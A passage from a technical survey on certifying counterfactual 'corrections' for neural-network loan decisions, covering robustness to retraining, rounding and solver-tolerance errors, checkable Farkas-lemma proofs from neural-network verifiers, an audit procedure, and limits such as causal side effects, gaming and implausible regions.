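| Method | Survived, breast cancer | Distance, breast cancer | Survived, HELOC | Distance, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
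| Wachter and colleagues' method | 67.8% | 1.157 | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.689 | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest accepted training input | 94.8% | 1.554 | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.571 | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, milder setting | 99.9% | 1.917 | 100.0% | 0.959 |

Worst-case methods sometimes require larger changes from applicants than necessary. On HELOC, APΔS required less than half the change that RNCE did, and its corrections still held up in most cases. But on the breast-cancer data, its smaller corrections failed in four cases out of ten. A lender that only fine-tunes its network can reasonably use the smaller corrections, but one that retrains from scratch cannot rely on them.

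RNCE's corrections often survived retraining, even though its certificate covered only tiny changes. Compared with taking the nearest accepted training input, adding the interval test raised survival on HELOC by 16 points and increased distance by about a tenth. The test helped there by filtering out borderline inputs. Kostrzewa and Zięba stress that RNCE's survival rate depends on how they retrained the networks, and that another procedure could invalidate many of the same corrections without contradicting any certificate.

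### Choosing d

How far the parameters move depends mainly on where retraining starts. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the largest parameter change over ten small updates that each started from the existing weights. It was about 0.0075 on the breast-cancer data and up to 0.05 on the other datasets. For networks trained from new starting points, the largest change was 0.62 to 0.71 on the breast-cancer data and 0.89 to 0.96 on a diabetes dataset. With d that large, APΔS found no correction for any input they tried.

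Two networks can be this far apart in their parameters and still behave the same way. Swapping the two hidden units of the example network, along with their weights, leaves every score unchanged. But the output weights change from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), so an interval abstraction would need d = 3 to include the swapped network. Two training runs can easily produce the same units in a different order. No useful value of d covers retraining from scratch, where Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter distance can be arbitrarily large.

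They suggest two ways of choosing d. A lender that fine-tunes its model can do so on samples of new data and record how far the parameters move. This method, using 10% of the new data, gave the larger values in their experiments. A lender that retrains from scratch can train several new networks, raise d until all the corrections in a validation set survive, and use that value for future applicants. This gave the smaller values, roughly the change that fine-tuning on 2% of the new data would cause. With this second method, the certificate is still valid for its intervals, but confidence that corrections will survive retraining depends on how closely the trial networks resemble the next real update.

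A lender that fine-tunes its model can check this assumption before deploying an update by comparing the new weights with those in the certificate. If none has moved by more than d, every outstanding certificate still holds. The comparison has to use the weights from when the certificate was issued, because three updates that each stay within d can add up to a change of 3d. The lender could also keep each parameter within its interval during fine-tuning, though this might reduce accuracy.

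Other methods replace the box of parameters with a set that better matches what retraining produces. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, consider all the models that fit the training data almost as well as the original. They approximate this set with an ellipsoid that is wide in directions where changing the parameters barely affects the fit. If θ is the original parameter vector, H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and ε the allowed loss of fit, the lowest score of a linear model at x is

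θ·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x).

A correction is robust if the value given by the formula stays at or above the threshold. The formula takes almost no time to compute and makes the search for the nearest correction a convex problem. For a neural network, however, Turbal and colleagues let only the last layer vary and use the outputs of the layer before it in place of x. Retraining usually changes the earlier layers too, and the guarantee does not cover those changes.

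*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses a probability distribution over the model's parameters to bound how far a correction's predicted probability can fall after the model is updated on new data. The bound is tighter when the update shifts the distribution less, but the lender has to know or assume how large the shift will be.

### Covering input errors and model changes together

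A correction can have both an input guarantee and a model guarantee and still fail when the applicant slightly misses the target and the network has also had a small update. For the target (0.7, 0.7), the original network accepts every input within an L-infinity distance of 0.05, with a lowest score of 0.1. Every network with parameters within 0.02 of the original accepts the target itself, with a lowest score of 0.128. But at least one of those networks rejects an applicant who lands at (0.65, 0.65), with a score of −0.064.

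Each guarantee assumes that the whole output margin of 0.3 is available. The input error can use up 0.2 of it and the parameter changes 0.172, which together exceed 0.3. For small r and d, the lowest score over both at once is

0.3 − 4r − 8.6d + 8rd.

The last term appears because the weights multiply the features, so a parameter change has slightly less effect when the features are smaller. With d = 0.02, the safe input radius shrinks from 0.075 to about 0.033. To keep a radius of 0.05 at this d, the correction has to move to about (0.72, 0.72).

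The interval program can compute this joint bound with little change. The user lets the features vary within the box instead of fixing them at the corrected input. The constraints remain linear as long as no feature is negative. Jiang and colleagues suggest a related extension, in which the correction is an interval and the network is fixed, but they did not test either version. The alternating search extends in the same way, and each entry on its list then pairs a displacement with a network.

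Sampling can also cover both if a verifier replaces the single run. The user draws 1,379 networks (the formula's result, rounded up) and has the verifier check the whole box on each one. If every check succeeds, the user can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the networks in the set accept every input in the box. This takes 1,379 verifier queries per correction, which is realistic for a small credit network but not for a network where a single query takes minutes. Once the retrained network exists, the lender needs only one query per outstanding correction to find out before deployment which applicants' advice no longer holds.

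## Rounding errors, solver tolerances and checkable proofs

The certificates described so far rely on exact arithmetic in both the network and the solver. In practice, both round numbers to a limited number of digits. The solver may therefore reach a wrong conclusion about the exact network, and even if its conclusion is right, the deployed network's scores may differ slightly from those of the exact network.

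Errors from rounding and solver tolerances are usually tiny, but a search for the nearest correction leaves no margin for them. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.4), the nearest correction with an L-infinity radius of 0.05 was (0.2, 1.15), and the worst corner of its box scores exactly 0.

### Solver tolerances

LP solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they cannot require a constraint to hold exactly. They accept a point that violates a constraint by no more than a small feasibility tolerance, which the user can usually adjust. The effect of a tolerance of, say, 0.000001 depends on what the solver is used to find.

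When the solver looks for an accepted input, its tolerance can cause it to return a rejected one. If the program requires a score of at least μ, the solver may return a point that scores only μ − 0.000001. Ignatiev and colleagues used a margin of μ = 0.0001, which is large enough to absorb this error, but a margin of 0.0000001 is not.

When the solver searches for a violating input, its tolerance relaxes the constraints. This can only add solutions, so it can cause false alarms but not false certificates. In the box of radius 0.0749999 around (0.7, 0.7), the lowest score is 0.0000004. The network accepts the whole box, but the solver may report the lower corner as rejected because its score is within the tolerance of 0. Computing that corner's score in exact arithmetic shows that the network accepts it.

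MILP solvers also have a tolerance for their on/off variables, and large big-M constants magnify it. Suppose the solver treats δ = 0.99999 as 1, and the constant is 100, as in the experiments of Maragno and colleagues. The constraint

h ≤ s + 100·(1 − δ)

then lets a unit's output h exceed its sum s by 0.001. If our applicant can change only x2, a search that requires a score of at least 0.001 could return x2 = 1.0495. The solver computes a score of 0.001 there, but the true score is −0.001. When no feature is negative, the sum inside h1 is at least −1, so a constant of 1 would be large enough and would make the error a hundred times smaller.

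Rounding inside the solver can also produce a false certificate, by making a feasible program look infeasible. Another cause is reading the wrong number from the solver's output. While a MILP solver minimises the score, it tracks the lowest score found so far and a lower bound on the score over the whole box, and it usually stops when the two are close. If it stops with a lowest found score of 0.00005 and a lower bound of −0.00002, it has not certified the box, because only the lower bound covers every input.

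No fixed tolerance is small for every network. Dividing the example network's output weights and its constant −0.5 by a million changes no decision, but it reduces the score at (0.7, 0.7) from 0.3 to 0.0000003, which is below the tolerance.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most networks run in single precision, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits. From 2^24 (16,777,216) to 2^25, this format can represent only even whole numbers. Consider the sum

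2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

In single precision, a computer working out 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24 and gets 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Double precision, which has 53 binary digits, gives 1 in either order.

Every unit in a network adds up many products, and rounding can make its output depend on the order of addition. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, this order varies with the software library, the processor and the number of inputs the network handles at once. The same network file can therefore give an applicant slightly different scores on two machines, or on one machine depending on whether the bank processes applications one at a time or in batches.

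Rounding can also break properties that are easy to prove on paper. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in single precision its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

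Converting an input to single precision may change it before it reaches the network. The nearest single-precision number to 0.65, for example, is about 0.649999976, so an applicant at the lower corner of the certified box around (0.7, 0.7) becomes a point just outside it. For features between 0 and 1, widening the box by 0.0000001 on each side covers this error, but any rescaling from dollars adds another.

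### When rounding breaks a certificate

Certificates are most fragile near the decision boundary. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this with a MILP verifier and two image classifiers. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, then looked for a misclassified image within the certified distance. They found one in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images per classifier and five ways of computing the convolutional layers.

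On the same graphics processor, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors failed in 32 of 64 cases, while plain matrix multiplication failed in 8. In 18 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified the worst input the verifier supplied, so no further search was needed.

Jia and Rinard chose images with almost no margin, and optimisation produces corrections that also have almost none. CROWN, a looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify an image without a margin. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing without a proof that the difference is large enough to cover the errors.

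Away from the boundary, the evidence is more reassuring. Murray looked for false certificates from the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which uses exact arithmetic, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates existed, but only at very small L2 radii:

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
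|---|---|---|
| half precision | 11 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| single precision | 24 | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| double precision | 53 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

A search around the test images found no false certificates in single precision at the radii normally used for these classifiers, between 0.141 and 0.3. A credit network in single precision would probably also be safe at a radius of 0.01 or 0.05 on features scaled from 0 to 1, provided the worst corner has some margin. In half precision, false certificates appeared at radii close to 0.01, so a lender's old certificates may no longer hold if it switches to that format to save memory.

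The reassurance does not extend to networks from an untrusted source. Murray altered the weights of the three classifiers to amplify rounding errors. Their exact behaviour was almost unchanged, and their test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. At the normal radii, the certifier then issued false certificates for at least 24, 204 and 370 test images, or up to 7.9% of the images it certified. A lender that buys its model from a vendor could not detect such a change by measuring accuracy.

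*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier can correctly bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. The researchers tested eight well-known verifiers on specially built networks, and each missed behaviour that appears only under certain precisions or orders of addition. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because its bounds still leave out the deployed network's rounding errors. Interval bounds are sound if the deployed network always performs the same operations in a known order and the verifier computes the bounds in that order, with the same precision and safe rounding.

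### A margin that covers rounding

Murray repairs the Lipschitz check by keeping the constant L for the exact network and adding a separate bound on how far rounding can move the computed score from the exact one. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can shift the score by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

Let E₁ be this bound at the corrected input x′, and E₂ the bound over the whole ball of radius e. For any input z in the ball:

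computed score at z ≥ exact score at z − E₂

exact score at z ≥ exact score at x′ − L·e

exact score at x′ ≥ computed score at x′ − E₁

Together, these inequalities show that the deployed network accepts every input in the ball that its number format can store, if

computed score at x′ > L·e + E₁ + E₂.

The bounds come from following the error through the network. Let Dₖ be a bound on the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer k. The input has no error, so D₀ = 0, and each layer then gives

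Dₖ = αₖ·Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

Here αₖ is slightly larger than the layer's operator norm and accounts for how much the layer can amplify the error it receives. The term βₖ covers the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers it adds. Murray also checks at each layer that no number can become too large for the format. The error bounds hold for any order of addition.

When the features are between 0 and 1, single-precision rounding changes the example network's score by less than 0.000001. At (0.7, 0.7), where the score is 0.3 and L is 4, allowing for two such errors reduces the certified radius from 0.075 to 0.0749995.

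In larger networks, the bounds can be much looser than the actual errors. Murray measured the share of test inputs that the check certifies with and without these bounds. The last column uses tighter bounds, obtained by also running the network in double precision on each input before deployment.

| Task | Exact network | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
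| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The network for photographs loses 27.2 points, while the network for 62 characters, which has the same architecture, loses only 1.2. Murray attributes this to the photographs' inputs, which are much larger relative to the radius. The physics task is closest to a loan decision because its inputs are 28 numeric features. Measurement recovers all but 1.3 points of its loss.

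The repaired check rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing at the normal radii on the altered networks. It still takes only milliseconds per input. It certified nothing in half precision, where the worst-case bounds are too loose to be useful.

The same idea works with any verifier. If someone has proved, rather than guessed, that rounding changes the score by at most E throughout the box, the verifier can search for an input with a score of E or less, instead of 0 or less. If no such input exists, the deployed network accepts every input in the box.

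A lender can also change the network so that rounding errors no longer affect its results. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights to multiples of one fixed step and unit outputs to multiples of another. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error. The lender would have to train and verify the network in this form, and could not convert an existing network and keep its certificates.

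Verifying the program code directly would account for rounding errors without a separate bound, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

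### Tolerances in the verification contest

The annual contest also needs a rule for what counts as a violating input when calculations are inexact. Under earlier rules, an input could violate the stated constraints by a small amount and still be accepted. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the question, because a claim can be true for the original box and false for a slightly larger one. One tool could then prove the claim while another refuted it, and both answers would have to count as correct.

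For example, the lowest score in the box of radius 0.0749 around (0.7, 0.7) is 0.0004, so the network accepts every input in the box. With an input tolerance of 0.0002, a tool could submit the point (0.6249, 0.6249), which scores −0.0004. The network rejects that point, but it lies just outside the box, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

In 2026 the organisers removed the input tolerance. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and sort the results as follows:

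| Input | Output | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| inside the box exactly | violates the claim exactly | correct, and refutes any "unsat" answer |
| inside the box exactly | within 0.0001 of violating it | full points, but refutes nobody |
| outside the box | any | not a valid violating input |

The output tolerance keeps tools from being penalized for arithmetic that differs slightly from the reference program's. For example, the lower corner of the box of radius 0.07499 scores 0.00004. A tool that submits this corner would earn full points, even though the network accepts it. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so an input very close to the boundary could be classified differently on another system. Using a fixed software version makes the verdict reproducible but does not give the exact score.

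A lender should likewise check that the input in a reported violation lies inside the original box, then run it on the system that makes the decisions. If that system accepts the input, the report does not disprove the promise, but the promise still needs a proof.

### A proof that anyone can check

Anyone can confirm a "sat" answer by running the network on the violating input. An "unsat" answer covers infinitely many inputs, so it needs a different kind of evidence. For linear constraints, a short list of numbers is sufficient evidence.

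Take the box of radius 0.05 around (0.7, 0.7), with h1 on and h2 off. A rejected input would have to satisfy:

x1 ≥ 0.65

x2 ≥ 0.65

2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 2.5

Adding twice the first inequality to twice the second gives 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 2.6, which contradicts the third. The infeasibility multipliers are 2, 2 and 1 for the first, second and third inequalities. Checking them takes a few multiplications and additions, and it doesn't matter how the solver found them.

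Such multipliers always exist. Farkas' lemma states that a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ, none of them negative, for which

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The combined inequality is then 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The 0.1 is the lowest score in the box. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. If the checker uses exact fractions, the solver's tolerances don't affect the result.

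A proof for the whole box also has to cover the other activation patterns:

| Case | A rejected input would need | Multipliers for x1 ≥ 0.65 and x2 ≥ 0.65 | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 and 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.3 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 2.5 | 2 and 2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 2.6 |
| h1 on, h2 on | x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 2.5 | 1 and 3 | x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 2.6 |

The checker confirms each contradiction and that the cases cover every possibility. In larger networks, the cases form a tree in which each branch point splits on the state of one unit and each end point has its own multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) adds certificates for intermediate results, such as h1 being on throughout the box, so that later steps can use those results.

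Solvers usually return rounded multipliers, which may not cancel the variables exactly. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, use a version of Farkas' lemma that allows for this. It describes the network by equations, together with a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. With h1 on and h2 off, the equations are:

x1 + x2 − 1 − h1 = 0

2·h1 − 0.5 − g = 0

Multiplying the first by −2 and the second by −1, then adding them, gives

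g − 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 2.5 = 0.

For a rejected input, g is at most 0 and both features are at least 0.65, so the left side is at most −0.1 and cannot equal 0. If the solver had returned −2.0001 instead of −2, a leftover term of 0.0001·h1 would remain. Because h1 is at most 0.5 in this box, the left side would still be at most −0.09998, and the proof would still work.

If the lowest score had been 0.00001 instead of 0.1, the same error would have invalidated the proof. An output margin therefore makes a certificate easier to check as well as safer to use.

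### Verifiers that write proofs

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, researchers prefer checking proofs to proving the verifier itself correct because verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, while a proof checker can be small. In 2022, the verifier Marabou began to produce proofs based on Farkas' lemma. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports that some of these proofs were wrong even though the "unsat" answers were right. Marabou's original checker also used rounded arithmetic, so it was vulnerable to rounding errors, one of the problems it was meant to guard against.

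The newer verifier PICID combines Marabou with a solver for true-or-false logic, which tracks the on/off choices. It writes its proofs in a standard format, and a separate program, Carcara, checks them in exact arithmetic. Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of queries from the contest, with time limits of 30 or 90 minutes. The table gives results without parallel processing.

| Queries | Units | "Unsat" answers | Fully valid proofs | Average time to verify | Average time to check |
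|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 95 | 94 | 631 s | 503 s |
| Control systems | 64 to 198 | 8 | 5 | 128 s | 45 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 246 | 200 | 165 s | 67 s |
| Digit images | 512 to 1,024 | 209 | 201 | 367 s | 18 s |

For 46 of the sentence queries and 8 of the digit queries, PICID found the answer during preprocessing and wrote no proof. More than 99% of the proofs it did write were fully valid, but Carcara rejected two on the control systems. In another case, PICID answered "unsat" although Marabou had found a violating input. PICID's proof contained a hole, a step it had marked as unproved, which showed what part of the search might be wrong.

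Writing proofs in the standard format instead of Marabou's own slowed Marabou by a factor of 1.18 to 1.6 on "unsat" queries. The larger drawback is that PICID does not use the leading verifiers' fast bounding methods, because those methods are harder to prove. It solved 137 of 180 aircraft queries in up to 90 minutes each, while α,β-CROWN solved all the aircraft queries in the 2026 contest in under two minutes each.

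NeuralSAT uses more of these fast methods and can also produce proofs. It gave 135 "unsat" answers on the aircraft queries, but only 58 came with a proof that passed its checker. Checking took 47 minutes on average, and the checker relies on a MILP solver with rounded arithmetic. For a small credit network, a lender could use a fast verifier to find a suitable box and PICID to produce a proof for it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces checking time by removing intermediate results that the final contradictions don't depend on.

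Proof checkers can have bugs too, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, which lets users run a program and prove theorems about it. They proved that the checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly, that splitting on a unit's state misses no inputs, and that its rules for tightening bounds are valid. They left proving the whole checker correct in a single theorem to future work. Their checker and Marabou's original both accepted all 90 proofs about a robot-navigation network, but theirs took about 106 seconds per proof, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original.

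A verifier can sometimes be proved correct itself, if it is simple enough. Tobler and colleagues did this for their Lipschitz certifier, which therefore needs no separate proof for each input. More powerful verifiers are harder to prove correct. According to Isac and colleagues, a recent verifier with a full correctness proof can handle only networks with a few units. *TorchLean* (2026) instead defines networks inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and accepts bounds from fast outside verifiers only after a small checker has confirmed them.

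PICID's proofs start from a list of equations and do not cover the preprocessing that produced it. If that step misreads a weight, the checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong network. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they need the rounding bound E. In the example box, setting E to 0.000001 changes the third inequality to 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 2.500001, and the multipliers 2, 2 and 1 still give a contradiction.

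### Auditing a certificate

A lender or an outside auditor can check a certified correction in seven steps:

1. Record the weights file, decision threshold, box, number format, software library, processor and batch size.
2. Run the suggested correction on the deployed system. Confirm that it lies in the box and that the network accepts it, then test the corners (if only a few features vary) and some random points.
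3. Find a proven bound E on the rounding error over the box, and widen the box to cover the conversion of inputs. Then have the verifier search for any score of E or less.
4. Have an independent program check the proof in exact arithmetic, and treat any hole as "unknown". If the verifier cannot write proofs, run a second verifier that shares no code with it. With a MILP solver, use the lower bound and make sure that it exceeds E by much more than the solver's tolerances.
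5. Rebuild the equations from the weights file with separate code, and compare them with the ones in the proof.
6. If the verifier reports a violating input, check without any tolerance that it lies in the original box, and run it on the deployed system. If the system accepts it, treat the claim as unproved.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the number format, library, processor or batch size changes, even if the weights stay the same.

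## What a valid certificate does not promise

If the proof is correct and a bound on rounding errors covers the deployed network, the applicant knows that the network accepts every input in the stated region. How much this helps depends on several things the proof leaves out, beginning with the features the correction does not mention.

### Features that the correction holds fixed

In the example network, an applicant who keeps x1 at 0.2 can choose any x2 from 1.06 to 1.2, and the network will accept. If x1 drifts to 0.1 in the meantime, the network accepts only if x2 is above 1.15, so almost two thirds of the interval no longer works. At x2 = 1.06, for example, the score is then −0.18.

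Each mortgage correction assumes that 19 of the 21 features will keep their original values. Even features that nobody can choose may change while the applicant is following the advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of a bank that promises a loan if the applicant increases their savings by a set amount. By the time the applicant has saved the money, their working hours have fallen slightly, and the classifier still predicts a default. The bank can then break its promise, leaving the applicant without the loan they saved for, or keep it and risk losing money and bankrupting the borrower.

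The uncertainty set includes features that the applicant cannot act on. In one income dataset, a radius of a tenth of a standard deviation covers age changes of up to 1.36 years in either direction.

Any verifier can do the same if the user also sets intervals for the fixed features. With x1 anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, the network accepts every x2 from 1.16 to 1.2, and the lowest score is 0.02. This protects the applicant whatever the reason for the drift, but it raises the smallest suggested x2 by 0.1. Protecting many features this way can require much larger changes from the applicant, because a box also includes combinations of drifts that never happen together.

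### Features that move together

An applicant's action often changes a feature that the certificate holds fixed. Suppose that raising x2 lowers x1 by a fifth as much. An applicant at (0.2, 0.4) who raises x2 to 1.2 then ends up at (0.04, 1.2), where the score is −0.02. Smaller increases give lower scores, so every value in the certified interval fails. The certificate is still valid, but only for applicants whose x1 stays at 0.2.

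Side effects can also help. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan once salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. If the balance stayed the same, the salary would have to rise to $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

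Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the suggested features is guaranteed to produce the intended input only if those features affect no others. They propose searching over actions instead, using a causal model to work out how each action changes the other features.

A causal model can also change the shape of the region. In an example from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, savings equal income plus an independent amount. An error d1 in income and a separate error d2 in savings then change income by d1 and savings by d1 + d2, which turns a square of possible errors into a parallelogram.

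Let x1 be income and x2 savings. The network accepts every point in the box of radius 0.05 around the correction (0.55, 0.85). Suppose income falls short by 0.05, which lowers savings by the same amount, and savings fall short by another 0.05 of their own. The applicant then lands at (0.5, 0.75), which is outside the box, and the network rejects them with a score of exactly 0.

For linear classifiers and linear causal equations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues derive the margin that such errors require:

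e·‖Jᵀa‖\*

The vector a contains the slopes, and the matrix J describes how an error in each feature spreads to the others. In a linear piece with slopes (2, 2), Jᵀa is (4, 2), so the margin for L-infinity errors rises from 4e to 6e. The parallelogram has flat sides, so linear programming can check it as easily as a box.

The resulting guarantee depends on the causal model, which is rarely known. For two of their datasets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the causal graph from earlier work and fitted the equations to data. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) therefore aims for actions that probably work. One of its methods averages over many possible causal models, and the other estimates how an action affects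 people similar to the applicant.

The impossibility result applies to promises about actions. Without a causal model, a lender can still promise to approve anyone whose features lie in the region when they reapply. The applicant then has to work out which actions would move their features into the region.

### Whether the network's decision is right

Zhang and colleagues' mortgage network predicts whether a borrower will default. They trained it to be cautious, and it catches 90% of defaults, but its precision is only 6%, so about 94 of every 100 applicants it rejects would have repaid.

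These figures and the network's 80% accuracy imply that it rejects about a fifth of applicants, although fewer than 2% default. A lender might accept this if defaults are very costly. But most people who receive a correction from this network were already good borrowers, and proving that the correction works does not reveal that rejecting them was a mistake.

One verified correction was a triangle in the plane of debt-to-income ratio and interest rate. It leans towards a lower debt-to-income ratio, as one would expect, but also towards a higher interest rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this might come from the training data. Around the subprime crisis of 2007 to 2009, lenders approved loans at irrationally low rates, and many of those borrowers later defaulted. The network may therefore have learned to associate low rates with default.

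They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the network has picked up a pattern from one period of lending. The network would still accept every point in the triangle, but paying more interest would not make an applicant any more likely to repay.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from improvement, a change in the real outcome that the model is meant to predict. It describes advice that leads only to acceptance as a recommendation to fool the predictor. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls this gaming. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

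Gaming can also make a correction fail sooner. Suppose every applicant the mortgage network rejects follows a correction that leaves their ability to repay unchanged. About 6% of them would default, compared with about 0.2% of the people it already accepts. Retraining on these loans would push the network towards rejecting the profile applicants reach by following the corrections.

Avasarala and colleagues analyse this cycle for linear scoring models. The lender publishes a model, applicants take the action that best balances score and cost, and the lender retrains on the results. A known causal graph describes how each action can change both the applicant's features and the true outcome. They prove that if applicants do not respond too strongly, the cycle settles on a model that further retraining does not change. In their experiments on credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced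 the incentive to game the model.

These results do not carry over directly to ReLU networks. In the linear model with quadratic costs, the best action is the same for every applicant, but a ReLU network's slopes differ from one linear piece to the next.

König and colleagues instead recommend actions that improve the outcome, and they design the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act, so that improvement leads to acceptance. This also requires correct causal knowledge, including how each action affects repayment.

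### Unrealistic and adversarial regions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's answer without changing anything meaningful about the input. Searching for the nearest correction is almost the same problem, and Polaris finds its first correction with a method designed for making adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) attributes the similarity to the basic definition of a closest counterfactual, which does not require the result to be plausible. One view discussed in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) is that adversarial examples are a subclass of counterfactual explanations.

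Stability does not rule them out, because a network can be wrong throughout a whole region. Zhang and colleagues suggest a minimum distance. The user picks a threshold σ, treats any correction δ larger than σ as non-adversarial, and adds this constraint to every linear piece:

‖δ‖ > σ

The allowed corrections now lie outside a ball, so they do not form a convex set. With two features and the L1 norm, the search must be split into four linear programs, one for each combination of increases and decreases.

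A minimum distance can also exclude good advice. The smallest mortgage correction lowers the loan-to-value ratio by 0.0076. Zhang and colleagues consider it sensible because smaller loans are less likely to default, but a threshold of 0.01 on that ratio would exclude the part of it closest to the original application, while a large increase in the interest rate would pass.

Later methods require the corrected input to resemble real data. *CF-OPT* (2024) treats this plausibility requirement as essential for excluding adversarial examples, but notes that researchers have not agreed on how to define it. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) looks for corrections where the data are dense. Vidal and Ferry describe a mixed-integer program for tree ensembles that includes an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that detects outliers. PROPLACE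 forms corrections as weighted averages of the applicant's input and nearby robust training inputs.

| Requirement | What it can fail to exclude |
|---|---|
| the change exceeds a minimum size | large changes that make no sense |
| the estimated density is high enough | unrealistic inputs where the estimate is wrong |
| the correction is itself a training input | real profiles that this applicant cannot reach |
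| an isolation forest does not flag the input | odd combinations that the forest misses |
| the correction is an average of suitable inputs | averages that fall in a gap between groups |

For example, (0.2, 1.3) and (1.3, 0.2) average to (0.75, 0.75), even if no applicant has ever had two values so close together. Restricting the search to training inputs avoids this problem, but where data are sparse, the nearest suitable input may be far away.

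A correction can also have a guarantee against retraining and still be an outlier, as Jiang and colleagues found with the iterative mixed-integer method.

Maragno and colleagues allow users to add plausibility constraints to the master problem, although their experiments used none. Such a constraint applies only to the suggested point, so the box around it may still contain unrealistic combinations of inputs. These combinations do not weaken the guarantee, which covers every realistic input in the box as well. But they can make the correction larger than necessary, because the network has to accept them too. The certificate is useless only if the box contains nothing the applicant could realistically reach.

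Plausibility constraints do not rule out gaming either. Someone with dummy accounts may look like an ordinary approved applicant, and a higher interest rate may look plausible because of the pattern in the training data.

### Categories and whole numbers

The mortgage data encodes property type as five yes-or-no inputs, one for each type. A box that lets each of these inputs take any value from 0 to 1 has 32 corners, but only five describe a home with exactly one type. The rest describe a home with no type or several. A verifier may find an input that the network rejects among these meaningless points, and so fail to certify a region where the network accepts every real application.

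Polaris avoids this by searching each property type separately. The applicant with the smallest correction needed a similar cut in the loan-to-value ratio whether they kept a single-family home or switched to a condominium or a cooperative share. Changing the property type adds 1 to the distance, as much as moving a numeric feature across its whole range.

The number of cases multiplies with each additional feature, so three features with five categories each require 125 searches. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by treating changeable categories as real numbers, so some of their corrections may not match any actual category. Maragno and colleagues note that letting categories vary would complicate the search for the worst input but leave the master problem unchanged.

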